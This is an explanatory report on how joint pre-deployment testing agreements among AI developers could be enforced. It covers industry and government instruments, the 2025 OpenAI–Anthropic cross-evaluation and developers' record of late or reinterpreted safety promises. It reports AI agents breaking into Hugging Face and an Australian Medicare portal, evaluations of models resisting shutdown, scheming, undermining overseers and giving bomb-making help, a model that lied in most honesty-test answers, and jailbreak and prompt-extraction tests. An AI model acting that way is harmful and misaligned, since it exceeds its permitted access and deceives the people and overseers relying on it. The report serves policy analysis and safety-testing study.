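# Enforcing joint pre-deployment testing agreements among AI developers

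## What joint testing agreements are and who could enforce them

Under a joint testing agreement, AI developers test one another's models, or submit them to a shared tester, and exchange the findings. These developers build the most capable general-purpose systems, which the industry calls frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI (since merged into SpaceX as SpaceXAI) are among the best known. Most of the testing is pre-deployment, meaning before the developer releases a model to the public. Testers mainly want to know whether a model could help someone do large-scale harm, for example by designing a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's computers, and whether it might escape its operators' control.

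A tester usually wants two versions of the same model. The release candidate is the version the developer intends to release, with its refusals and filters working, and it shows what an ordinary user will encounter. The safeguards-off version has its refusals and filters reduced or removed, and it shows what the model can do for a user who gets around them. Handing over the safeguards-off version is more nerve-racking for developers. They still frequently give such models to the government testing centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

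Promises of this kind became more common in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and drafted a contract in 2026, while governments, industry bodies and King Charles III collected broader commitments from a larger group of companies. No AI developer is publicly known to have formally enforced such an agreement against another. Anyone asking what happens when a developer delivers late or only in part therefore has to infer the answer from the wording of the promises, contract law and the experience of other industries.

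### Why a developer would open an unreleased model, and why it might refuse

The most obvious reason to let outsiders test a model is that they know attacks the developer has not thought of. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its refusals) that works against one company's model often works on another's with small changes, so a developer that hears of it early can fix the weakness before criminals find it. Six large developers already share such information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks by February 2026, and this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum is assessing its own programme and gives no example of a specific vulnerability that a company fixed, though its claim is modest.

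Government testers can work in classified settings and call on national-security specialists from several agencies, which a company cannot easily arrange for itself.

Early access also gives the people who defend computer systems more time to prepare. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the news alarmed US officials enough to turn a hands-off administration towards testing. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said in Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* that it makes sense to let operators of critical infrastructure find and patch their weak points before such capabilities become common.

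A developer may also agree to voluntary testing because it expects this to prevent compulsory testing. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all praised President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up a voluntary government review. The companies spoke of security and American leadership, so this motive is an inference. But the order expressly states that it creates no licensing requirement, which had some value for all three companies.

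Trade secrets are an obvious worry. A rival with a few weeks of access to an unreleased model learns how good it is and roughly when it will ship, and could use the model's answers as training material. Members of the Frontier Model Forum address this by restricting use. The Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which a recipient may use what it learns, all tied to safety or security. The Forum also concedes in the brief that firms withhold information for fear of regulators and lawsuits. A written finding that a model can plan a cyberattack helps engineers, but after an attack it would help a plaintiff's lawyer just as much. The Forum warns that firms would rationally tell fellow members less about a weakness if doing so also triggered a duty to report it to a regulator.

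Companies have fought most openly over delay. An earlier draft of the June order gave the US government up to 90 days with a model before release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), which drew on reporting by Semafor, Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks each telephoned Trump in the hours before a signing ceremony planned for 21 May. Trump called it off, and the order he signed twelve days later had a window of 30 days. Industry executives had wanted about 14. All this concerned a review that no company had to accept! (OpenAI had supported the longer draft, so the developers did not speak with one voice.)

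Bad publicity is harder to measure. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a forum comment, suggests that legal and communications staff would more readily approve sharing sensitive safety research with other laboratories than with the public. This sounds right, but it is a guess. Reviewers may also have their own interest in delaying or blocking a model. Jain worried that a government could use an opaque security review as a pretext to block a model it disliked for political reasons. A competitor has a commercial motive to misuse testing in the same way, because its own product faces less competition while the testing continues.

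The tester takes risks too. It spends staff and computing time on another developer's product. If its next model resembles the one it tested, the tester may be accused of copying. If it finds nothing wrong with a model that later causes harm, it will share the blame.

### Declarations, contracts, membership rules and statutes

Two hypothetical developers, North and South, each promise to give the other a release candidate and a safeguards-off version 30 days before release. Each also promises to test what it receives and report its findings within 20 days. North then sends its release candidate 12 days late and never sends the safeguards-off version.

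North breaches the agreement if it fails to do what it promised on time. North cures the breach by fixing it after the due date, within whatever extra time the agreement allows. A remedy is what South can obtain as the injured party, such as money, a court order or release from its own duties.

How much of this South can get depends on the kind of commitment the two companies made. A declaration is a public statement of what the signatories intend to do. If North and South issued only a declaration, South can do little more than complain and stop opening its own models to North.

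A contract is an exchange of promises that the parties mean to be legally binding and that is definite enough for a court to apply. With a contract, South can sue, or go to a private arbitrator if the two companies agreed on one. A member of the public normally cannot sue, because a contract gives rights to the parties and few others.

A membership rule is a duty that a company accepts by joining an organization. The organization enforces the rule itself and can warn, fine, suspend or expel members as far as its constitution allows, but expulsion is a penalty only if membership benefits the company.

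A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and it binds North even if North never agreed to it. A public authority usually decides whether to act on it, so South may have no say in whether it is enforced. One example is the European Union's AI Act, which requires safety testing of the most powerful models.

Titles are a poor guide to which kind a text belongs to, and the word "voluntary" is a worse one. No company has to sign a contract or a declaration, but a company that signs a contract must perform it, while one that signs a declaration remains free not to follow it. A press release announcing a "voluntary agreement" could therefore describe a duty that a court would enforce or no duty at all, and only the text of the agreement can settle which.

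### Six instruments and who could act on them

Six instruments bear on testing or sharing among frontier developers. Their published terms, as of early December 2026, compare as follows.

| Instrument | Signatories | Duty on testing or sharing | Deadline | Legal status | Stated consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum information-sharing agreement, March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Exchange of information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, among members only | None published | Signed agreement, "voluntary" in the words of the Frontier Model Forum; full text not public | None published |
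| CAISI testing agreements, August 2024, extended May 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic; since May 2026 also Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Government evaluation before and after release; joint research | None in the announcement by NIST | Voluntary agreements with a government centre | None in the announcement |
| US framework for testing hacking capabilities, August 2026 | No public list | Government access to the most powerful models before release | Up to 30 days before release | Voluntary, under an executive order that disclaims any licensing duty | None published |
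| White House Accord, September 2026 | Alphabet (Google), Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceXAI | Internal controls, a team to run them, an external auditor, a board committee | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, set afterwards | Voluntary; "morally binding" in Trump's phrase | None announced |
| Paris call, November 2026 | Six states; ten AI companies, among them Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | Access for independent experts, early warnings, publication of non-sensitive results | None reported | Non-binding declaration | None reported |
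| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | Rigorous testing of capabilities that could do grave or irreversible harm | None reported | Unclear; probably a declaration | None reported |

The Dumfries House Principles would give an injured party the weakest basis for enforcement. King Charles III convened the talks behind them, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, published the text on 4 December 2026. According to ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026), one of the ten principles is that capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm must undergo rigorous tests. The article does not specify who runs the tests, on which version of a model, or by when. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, wrote that it was unclear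 whether the principles are binding. It is safest to read the text as a declaration, because its drafters did not intend it as a regulatory system and it sets no deadline and names no one to judge compliance.

President Macron of France launched the Paris call, which makes much more specific promises, on 9 November 2026. Developers promise to build in ways to interrupt a model's operation, to inform the public about known risks, and to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in standard formats in a shared public repository.

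Reports differ slightly on who signed. The German news agency dpa-AFX, in *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen*, listed Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, while Global News also counted Japan, whose prime minister took part in the meeting. More importantly, the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, BetaKit noted.

Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) pointed out that the French presidency's communiqué contained no timetable and no sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the content but that such promises never work without regulators to follow them up. Nobody has that job, but the repository could help a little if the signatories build it, because a missing entry is easy to spot when everyone's results are in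 one place and one format.

Company leaders signed the White House Accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, with Trump on 29 September 2026. None of its four commitments, set out in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, is a promise to let another developer see a model. Each company picks its own outside examiner, who is an auditor or evaluator. On 3 December, officials and the signatories agreed on a schedule, quoted from the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

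LaCasse described these deadlines as binding, but the White House worded some commitments more firmly than others. The companies "agreed" to the auditor and "committed" to the minimum standards, but they only "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January. A company that tried to meet that last deadline and missed it would arguably have kept its promise. LaCasse added that nobody knows what would happen if a company failed to comply.

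One public body, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), might still act on a broken Accord promise. It can pursue companies that deceive consumers, and ignoring a public safety commitment could count as deception. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* relays this argument and treats it as what makes the Accord enforceable. The FTC has not brought such a case over the Accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors. An FTC case would also do little for a company in South's position, because the agency chooses its own cases and has no duty to get South the access it missed.

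ABP Live's *AI Gets New Name* reports that the Accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to discuss safety standards, and that its measures may later become law. The Accord currently has no disciplinary body, and neither do the Paris and Dumfries texts, so none of them is a membership rule. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI may come closer to having one.

The two American testing arrangements give outsiders access to actual models. Under the June order, a developer first asks the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials decide this using classified benchmarks for hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer may let the government test it before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had completed the framework by early August. On 4 August officials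 discussed it with companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, with no plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) found that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the secrecy.

It is hard to say what would count as a breach of this framework. "Up to 30 days" reads as a maximum, so a developer that gives testers only three days is within the limit. The unpublished terms may contain a minimum, but only insiders could tell when a developer fails to meet it. Because the order rules out any permit requirement, the government cannot use it to delay a release. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the order in June but wanted it to give the government that power.

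The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing centre inside NIST, has a separate agreement with each developer. It made the first ones with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Individual negotiation suggests that the agreements contain real terms, and some, such as confidentiality, may well be contractual. But the public announcement includes no delivery date or sanction and refers to "voluntary product improvements", so a developer seems free to release a model even after an alarming test result. CAISI also lacked permanent legal standing as of May 2026, and bills to provide it had not passed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

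Yet CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models that were still unreleased, so developers do hand over models without any visible threat of punishment. How fully they comply is unclear, because nobody has published how many models CAISI should have received, how many arrived late, or how many came without the safeguards-off version.

Part of the explanation may lie outside the agreements, because the US government is also a customer. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". The dispute was not about testing, but a developer considering refusing to cooperate with CAISI would presumably take it into account.

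The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is the only one between developers. All the members signed it in March 2025, and the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with company lawyers on its scope and legal protections, which suggests that it is a contract. The Forum's progress update describes the agreement as one that "enables" signatories to share. On that wording, members seem to have legal cover to share but no duty to, so a member that withheld a dangerous finding would probably not be in breach. But a member that used a rival's disclosure to build a better product would be outside the nine permitted purposes, and the rival might have a claim. Because the full agreement is not public, outsiders can only infer whether it is enforceable, and the forum commenter gave up on that question.

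Sharing of this kind depends on reciprocity, so the other members can stop sharing with a company that only takes, even if no clause provides for it. But the published categories cover information about weaknesses, threats and capabilities, not access to a rival's unreleased model. North and South could both be Forum members in good standing, and South would still have no right to see North's release candidate before the public does unless the two companies had a separate agreement granting it.

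## How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other in 2025, and the contract they drafted in 2026

As far as is publicly known, OpenAI and Anthropic have come closer than any other two developers to an agreement like the one between North and South. They tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, apparently on little more than goodwill. Early in 2026 their lawyers worked on a binding contract to do it again. The 2025 tests and the draft contract both left out unreleased models.

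### The tests of summer 2025

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). Customers were already using all six models. Both companies published their results on 27 August. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in early August, after Anthropic finished testing, so Anthropic did not test the model that mattered most when the results came out.

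Each company tested the other's models through the public API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. Each also relaxed for the other some of the external filters that screen what goes into and comes out of its models, but left in place the refusals trained into the models themselves. The testers therefore got less than the safeguards-off version that North promised South, although Dataconomy's *openai and anthropic team up for joint ai safety study* (2025) described the arrangement as access to versions with reduced safety measures, which is easy to misread. Anthropic had a safeguards-off version of Claude Opus 4, trained to help with anything, and used it for its own tests, but OpenAI tested the public version.

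Anthropic tested how models behave when a situation tempts or pressures them. It checked whether they would flatter a deluded user, help with a crime, resist being shut down, leak evidence of wrongdoing to the press, or undermine the people checking them. A Claude-based program invented the scenarios and played the user, and Claude then scored about 1,250 conversations, some as long as 80 turns. Because Claude was scoring a competitor's models, Anthropic withheld the name of the model from the scorer, though a few models revealed their identity. OpenAI mostly reused its in-house tests, which covered jailbreaks, invented facts, deceptive scheming, and whether a model puts its developer's instructions above a user's.

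The most worrying result is hard to quantify. Bowman and colleagues found that, under instructions that encouraged it, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave simulated users detailed help with bomb recipes and with planning attacks on sporting events, usually after a plain request. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but required more persuasion. Mistaken refusals were rare in these extreme scenarios, at about 4% for o3 and under 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

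OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its tests for invented facts. Its own o3 and o4-mini declined less often and invented more facts. In another test, OpenAI hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. If OpenAI had run only the password test, its report would have given Anthropic nothing to fix, and OpenAI could still have claimed to have tested the models. OpenAI writes that it keeps making its tests harder so that models stop getting perfect scores, but a less willing tester could choose an easy test on purpose.

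A tester can also get a rival's score wrong. In one jailbreak test, the automatic grader made mistakes, and the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for those errors. The two companies exchanged results before publishing to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings, which seems sensible when a company is about to publicize flaws in a competitor's product.

Neither company mentions a duty to test, a deadline or a consequence for failing to comply when describing how it set up the exercise. Anthropic writes only that the two "agreed to evaluate each other's public models". They may have signed an unpublished agreement about confidentiality. But if OpenAI had relaxed its filters two weeks late, or tested Sonnet 4 and skipped Opus 4, it would not have broken any published term.

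The 2025 joint testing worked without any threat of punishment. *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025) called it a rare collaboration at a time of fierce competition. According to AiNews' *OpenAI and Anthropic Share Models for Joint AI Safety Testing*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini both wanted to extend joint testing to more subjects and to future models. The exchange is decent evidence that two rivals can cooperate without such a threat when the models are already on sale and the results come out after the next product has launched, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do with a launch at stake.

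### Anthropic withdraws OpenAI's general access

Around the start of August 2025, after the tests but before the reports, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. SQ Magazine reported that Anthropic did this because OpenAI had violated its terms of service. Anthropic told Wired at the time that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools, and that OpenAI would keep its access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

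Anthropic decided for itself that OpenAI had broken the terms, and it controlled OpenAI's access, so it needed no court or arbitrator. A lawsuit over the same violation might have taken years, and Anthropic would have had to prove what the violation had cost it.

Anthropic could presumably withdraw the exception for safety testing, since it had given an assurance to a magazine, not a contractual right. It is also unclear what the exception covers. An engineer who measures how well Claude finds software flaws may be evaluating safety or studying a competitor's product, and quite possibly both. Without an agreed definition, the company that runs the API decides how to classify the work.

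South could put the same kind of pressure on North. If North doesn't send its safeguards-off version, South can immediately close its API to North's engineers. This hurts North only if its engineers want to use South's model, as OpenAI's evidently wanted to use Claude. If South also closes access for safety testing, North can no longer look for faults in South's model, so South's own users lose some protection because of what North did.

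### The contract drafted in 2026

The Information, a technology news site, first reported the contract on 21 September 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. SBS, a South Korean broadcaster, gave one of the fuller accounts in *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*. Early in 2026, the companies and their lawyers had worked to finalise a legally binding agreement to look for weaknesses and hidden dangers in each other's models. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the other's data. The draft excluded unreleased models, as AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* makes explicit.

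Anyone who pays can already use these models, but a customer can lose access quickly, as OpenAI did in 2025. A contract could have made access for testing a right rather than a favour, and a court could have awarded money to a company that lost that access. It is not known whether the draft would have done this. No public account of it mentions a testing schedule, a limit on either company's power to end the other's access, or a penalty.

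The promise about data guards against a rival training its own model on the tested model's answers, a practice known as distillation. But a tester also needs those answers as evidence, and both 2025 reports quote the other company's models. If "data" in the draft included a model's answers, a tester would have had to delete the evidence for its findings, and could not have produced a transcript if the developer disputed one. The draft may well have included an exception, but the public summaries are too short to tell.

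What became of the draft is unclear. Press accounts differ, mostly in their verb tenses:

- **The talks took place in the past, and nobody will say how they ended.** According to SBS, a person who knew about the talks told The Information it was unclear whether the companies had concluded the deal before OpenAI's security incidents in July. Both companies declined to comment.
- **The talks continue.** Mint reported that the two companies "are negotiating", as did NDTV Profit's *OpenAI And Anthropic Negotiate Deal To Stress Test Each Other's AI Systems*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, added that details might change as the negotiations went on. The Chinese financial news service behind 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* had it both ways, with talks under way in the headline and talks "earlier this year" in the text.
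- **The companies gave up.** Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the deal had died. His source was a summary on The AI Daily Brief, a podcast, and he quoted the coverage as saying that the companies abandoned it "for unknown reasons".

Nearly all of these reports name The Information as their source, so they are not independent, and AzerNEWS attributes its report to one person with direct knowledge of the talks. The Information wrote in its headline that the companies "neared" a deal, and its opening lines place the search for a solution in "the recent past". The writers who put "are negotiating" probably made a mistake while rewriting the story in a hurry. The companies may have abandoned the deal, but Ehsan does not name the reporter who established this, and he heard the claim at least second-hand. The safest reading is that the lawyers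 came close to a deal early in 2026 and that the public does not know what happened next, including whether the companies signed.

Ehsan says the deal failed for unknown reasons, though it is not certain that it failed. His guesses are the familiar worries about trade secrets, distillation and lawsuits. Elon Musk, who has proposed that rivals review one another's models before release, has also said that a developer would face enormous liability if it released a model after a rival's warning. These worries are good reasons to be nervous about sharing an unreleased model, but they fit the draft less well. It covered only products on sale, from which any customer can already collect answers, and its promise not to keep data addressed distillation, at least on paper. Liability is the most plausible guess of the three, because a developer that left a model on sale after a rival's warning would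 also have to justify that decision.

The two companies were still discussing safety in September, when OpenAI told reporters that it was working on the subject with both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy work, said this had been going on for several weeks but gave no details, as InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reported. Lawyers have warned that such cooperation could breach competition law. The talks might include mutual testing, though nobody has said so publicly, and neither company is known to have announced a signed testing agreement with the other since.

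OpenAI has meanwhile signed agreements with testers that do not compete with it, though these give Anthropic no right to test anything. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names the testers as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and reports that OpenAI linked the work to its commitments under the White House Accord. Depending on what an assessment requires, assessors may see source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). Apollo will also work with some unreleased OpenAI models. OpenAI is therefore prepared to show outsiders much more than the draft would have shown Anthropic, so its reluctance probably has more to do with Anthropic being a competitor than with secrecy in general.

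### What a version covering unreleased models would have needed

The draft could rely on public facts about commercial models, such as their existence, their names and whether their APIs work. These facts are not public for an unreleased model. South cannot see when North plans to release its next model, so it cannot tell when the 30 days begin. North would have to notify South of the planned date and of any change to it. North would also have to set up private access, secure enough to prevent leaks, and identify exactly which version it was handing over. After release, South would need a way to check that the public got the model South had tested.

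The two companies also got different access in the 2025 exercise, although they had made the same promise and neither broke it. OpenAI could read the reasoning that the Claude models wrote out before answering, and it reproduced some of it in its report. Anthropic had to leave out every test that depended on a model's private reasoning. It also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because the model did not work with the API that Anthropic's tools supported best. Similarly, if North delivers a model on time that South's tools cannot run, South may lose half of its 20 days rebuilding them. OpenAI concluded that more standardized testing software would make future rounds easier. A pre-deployment agreement would have to specify the form of access as well as the model. It would also have to list the safeguards-off version separately, because relaxing a filter on a public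 API does not produce that version.

North and South would have much less time. About seven weeks passed between the end of Anthropic's tests and publication, which did little harm because the models were already in use. Bowman and colleagues were even somewhat reassured by this, since major surprises seemed unlikely in models that had been out for a while. South would have no such record, and a report published seven weeks after testing might describe a model that millions of people are already using. North and South would therefore have to agree on what happens if South finds something serious on day 19. They could require North to delay the release, require only a written reply, or let North ignore the finding. Nobody had to settle this in 2025 because the models had already been released.

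Even a complete agreement of this kind might take effect too late. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The draft as described would not have covered those agents, even if both companies had signed and followed it. A duty to hand over a release candidate 30 days before launch might not have covered them either, because a model can do damage during its developer's own tests, before the company has set a launch date. To cover such a model, the agreement would need a second deadline, tied to the model's first wide use inside the company.

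## How developers have kept earlier promises on testing and disclosure

North sent one model 12 days late and never sent the other. AI developers have also been late and incomplete in keeping promises to governments and the public. They have rewritten promises or read them so narrowly that they no longer applied, and outsiders cannot check some of their promises. This record shows what developers have done when a promise conflicted with a launch, but it is only indirect evidence of how North would treat South, since no developer made these promises to a rival.

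### Late

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework sets out which severe dangers a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories.

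xAI published a draft that month, consisting mostly of placeholders according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group The Midas Project. The company then gave itself until 10 May to finish. It missed that date too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported, and published a fuller version in August, six months after the Seoul deadline. In July it had released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading developers usually publish alongside a new model, according to Fortune (2025). The delay would have mattered much less if xAI had released nothing in the meantime.

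xAI's lateness was easy to prove because the company had named a date. Several other signatories published nothing. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated that December, the testing group METR listed twelve companies with published policies. By then twenty companies had promised one, the original sixteen and four that joined after Seoul. Six of the original sixteen are not on METR's list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish a full framework. Mistral signed the Paris call four months later.

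OpenAI was late by most people's standards in warning Australia about a breach by one of its agents, although no published promise set a deadline. On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data but, according to the government, no personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the rest from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of old agent runs. OpenAI warned Australia on 10 September, at least 29 days later, by emailing an address that the agency responsible for Medicare keeps for public tip-offs.

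The agency found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and did not confirm the vulnerability until 15 September. The prime minister's office was informed nine days after the email arrived, so the Australian government was responsible for some of the delay. But the email did not contain enough information for officials. AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* reports that they were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. If South had to prove when North gave notice in a similar sequence of events, it could argue for any of several dates.

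Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then to the press. Officials began to examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry. He said the company had learnt "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. This suggests that OpenAI had waited until it knew more. Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and support mandatory reporting of breaches. A tester could make the same mistake by holding back a serious but incomplete finding, and South has only 20 days to report.

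### Incomplete

Google's documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro were also late, but their omissions caused more of the dispute. At Seoul, Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks and to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in testing. The companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, but the passages critics cite set no date for publishing the results.

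PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, lists what appeared and when:

- **25 March 2025:** Google let anyone use the model free of charge and published nothing about safety testing.
- **3 April:** Google's head of product for Gemini explained that there was no model card, a summary of how a developer built and tested a model, because the release was "experimental".
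- **9 April:** Google did not answer a reporter's direct questions about whether the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, had taken part.
- **16 April:** Google published a model card, 22 days after launch, with no mention of outside testing.
- **28 April:** Google added that outside testers had been involved but did not name them.

The card was six pages long. A longer report followed in late June, and it did not name the testers either.

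On 29 August, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter that PauseAI published (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had checked Gemini 2.5. TIME established that AISI did not have access before release. Both statements can be true if AISI tested the model after launch, but a test then could not have helped Google decide whether to launch.

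PauseAI's complaint about the lack of detail is stronger than its complaint about the delay. Google had promised to explain the role of governments and for five months did not. On timing, PauseAI alleges only that Google broke the spirit of its promise, and it could hardly allege more because the promise had no due date. The parliamentarians asked Google to supply the missing terms by defining deployment as the moment the public can use a model, publishing future reports on a set timetable, and naming every outside tester and the dates of testing. South would want the same from North, because otherwise North could call its release "experimental" and argue that the 30 days had not begun.

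Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, according to Nolan. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because, it said, the model was "not a frontier model".

### Rewritten or reinterpreted

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to put specified safeguards in place or pause if a model reached certain dangerous capabilities. In February 2026, the company published version 3.0, which dropped the core commitment to pause. The old promise had no due date, and Gallagher does not accuse Anthropic of breaking it before changing it.

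Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained the change by saying that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because declaring that they had those capabilities could halt Anthropic while its competitors carried on. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

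Critics reply that a promise is of little use if the company drops it once it becomes burdensome. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies when they became inconvenient. Future of Life Institute reviewers called the change "moving goalpost", and according to the index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Anthropic also wrote a separate, less detailed document to comply with a new California law on safety frameworks, so its more detailed promises stayed voluntary and it could still change them.

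Karnofsky's worry is partly about who runs the test. If South tests North's model, North's staff face less pressure because they no longer decide alone whether the model is dangerous. South has its own commercial motive, though. North also needs South's consent to change their contract, whereas Anthropic could replace its policy by itself.

Developers can get a similar result without changing a promise's wording, by deciding that it does not cover the model they want to release. Gallagher describes three examples.

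The framework that xAI finally published ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. The company said the threshold did not apply because this was a coding model.

In February 2026, OpenAI rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for hacking ability. Under OpenAI's own framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and argued that it needed those safeguards only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, an ability it has no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous.

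Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. On 12 February 2026 it released a new version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, then added that Google had run further evaluations before launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that users had been using an unannounced model for seven days, which is plausible but unproven.

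Gallagher was writing for a campaigning watchdog, and OpenAI and Google both dispute the watchdog's reading of their promises. Nobody was responsible for deciding who was right, so each company acted on its own reading. If North and South also fail to appoint someone to settle such disputes, North can call its next model a minor update and send South nothing.

### Impossible for outsiders to check

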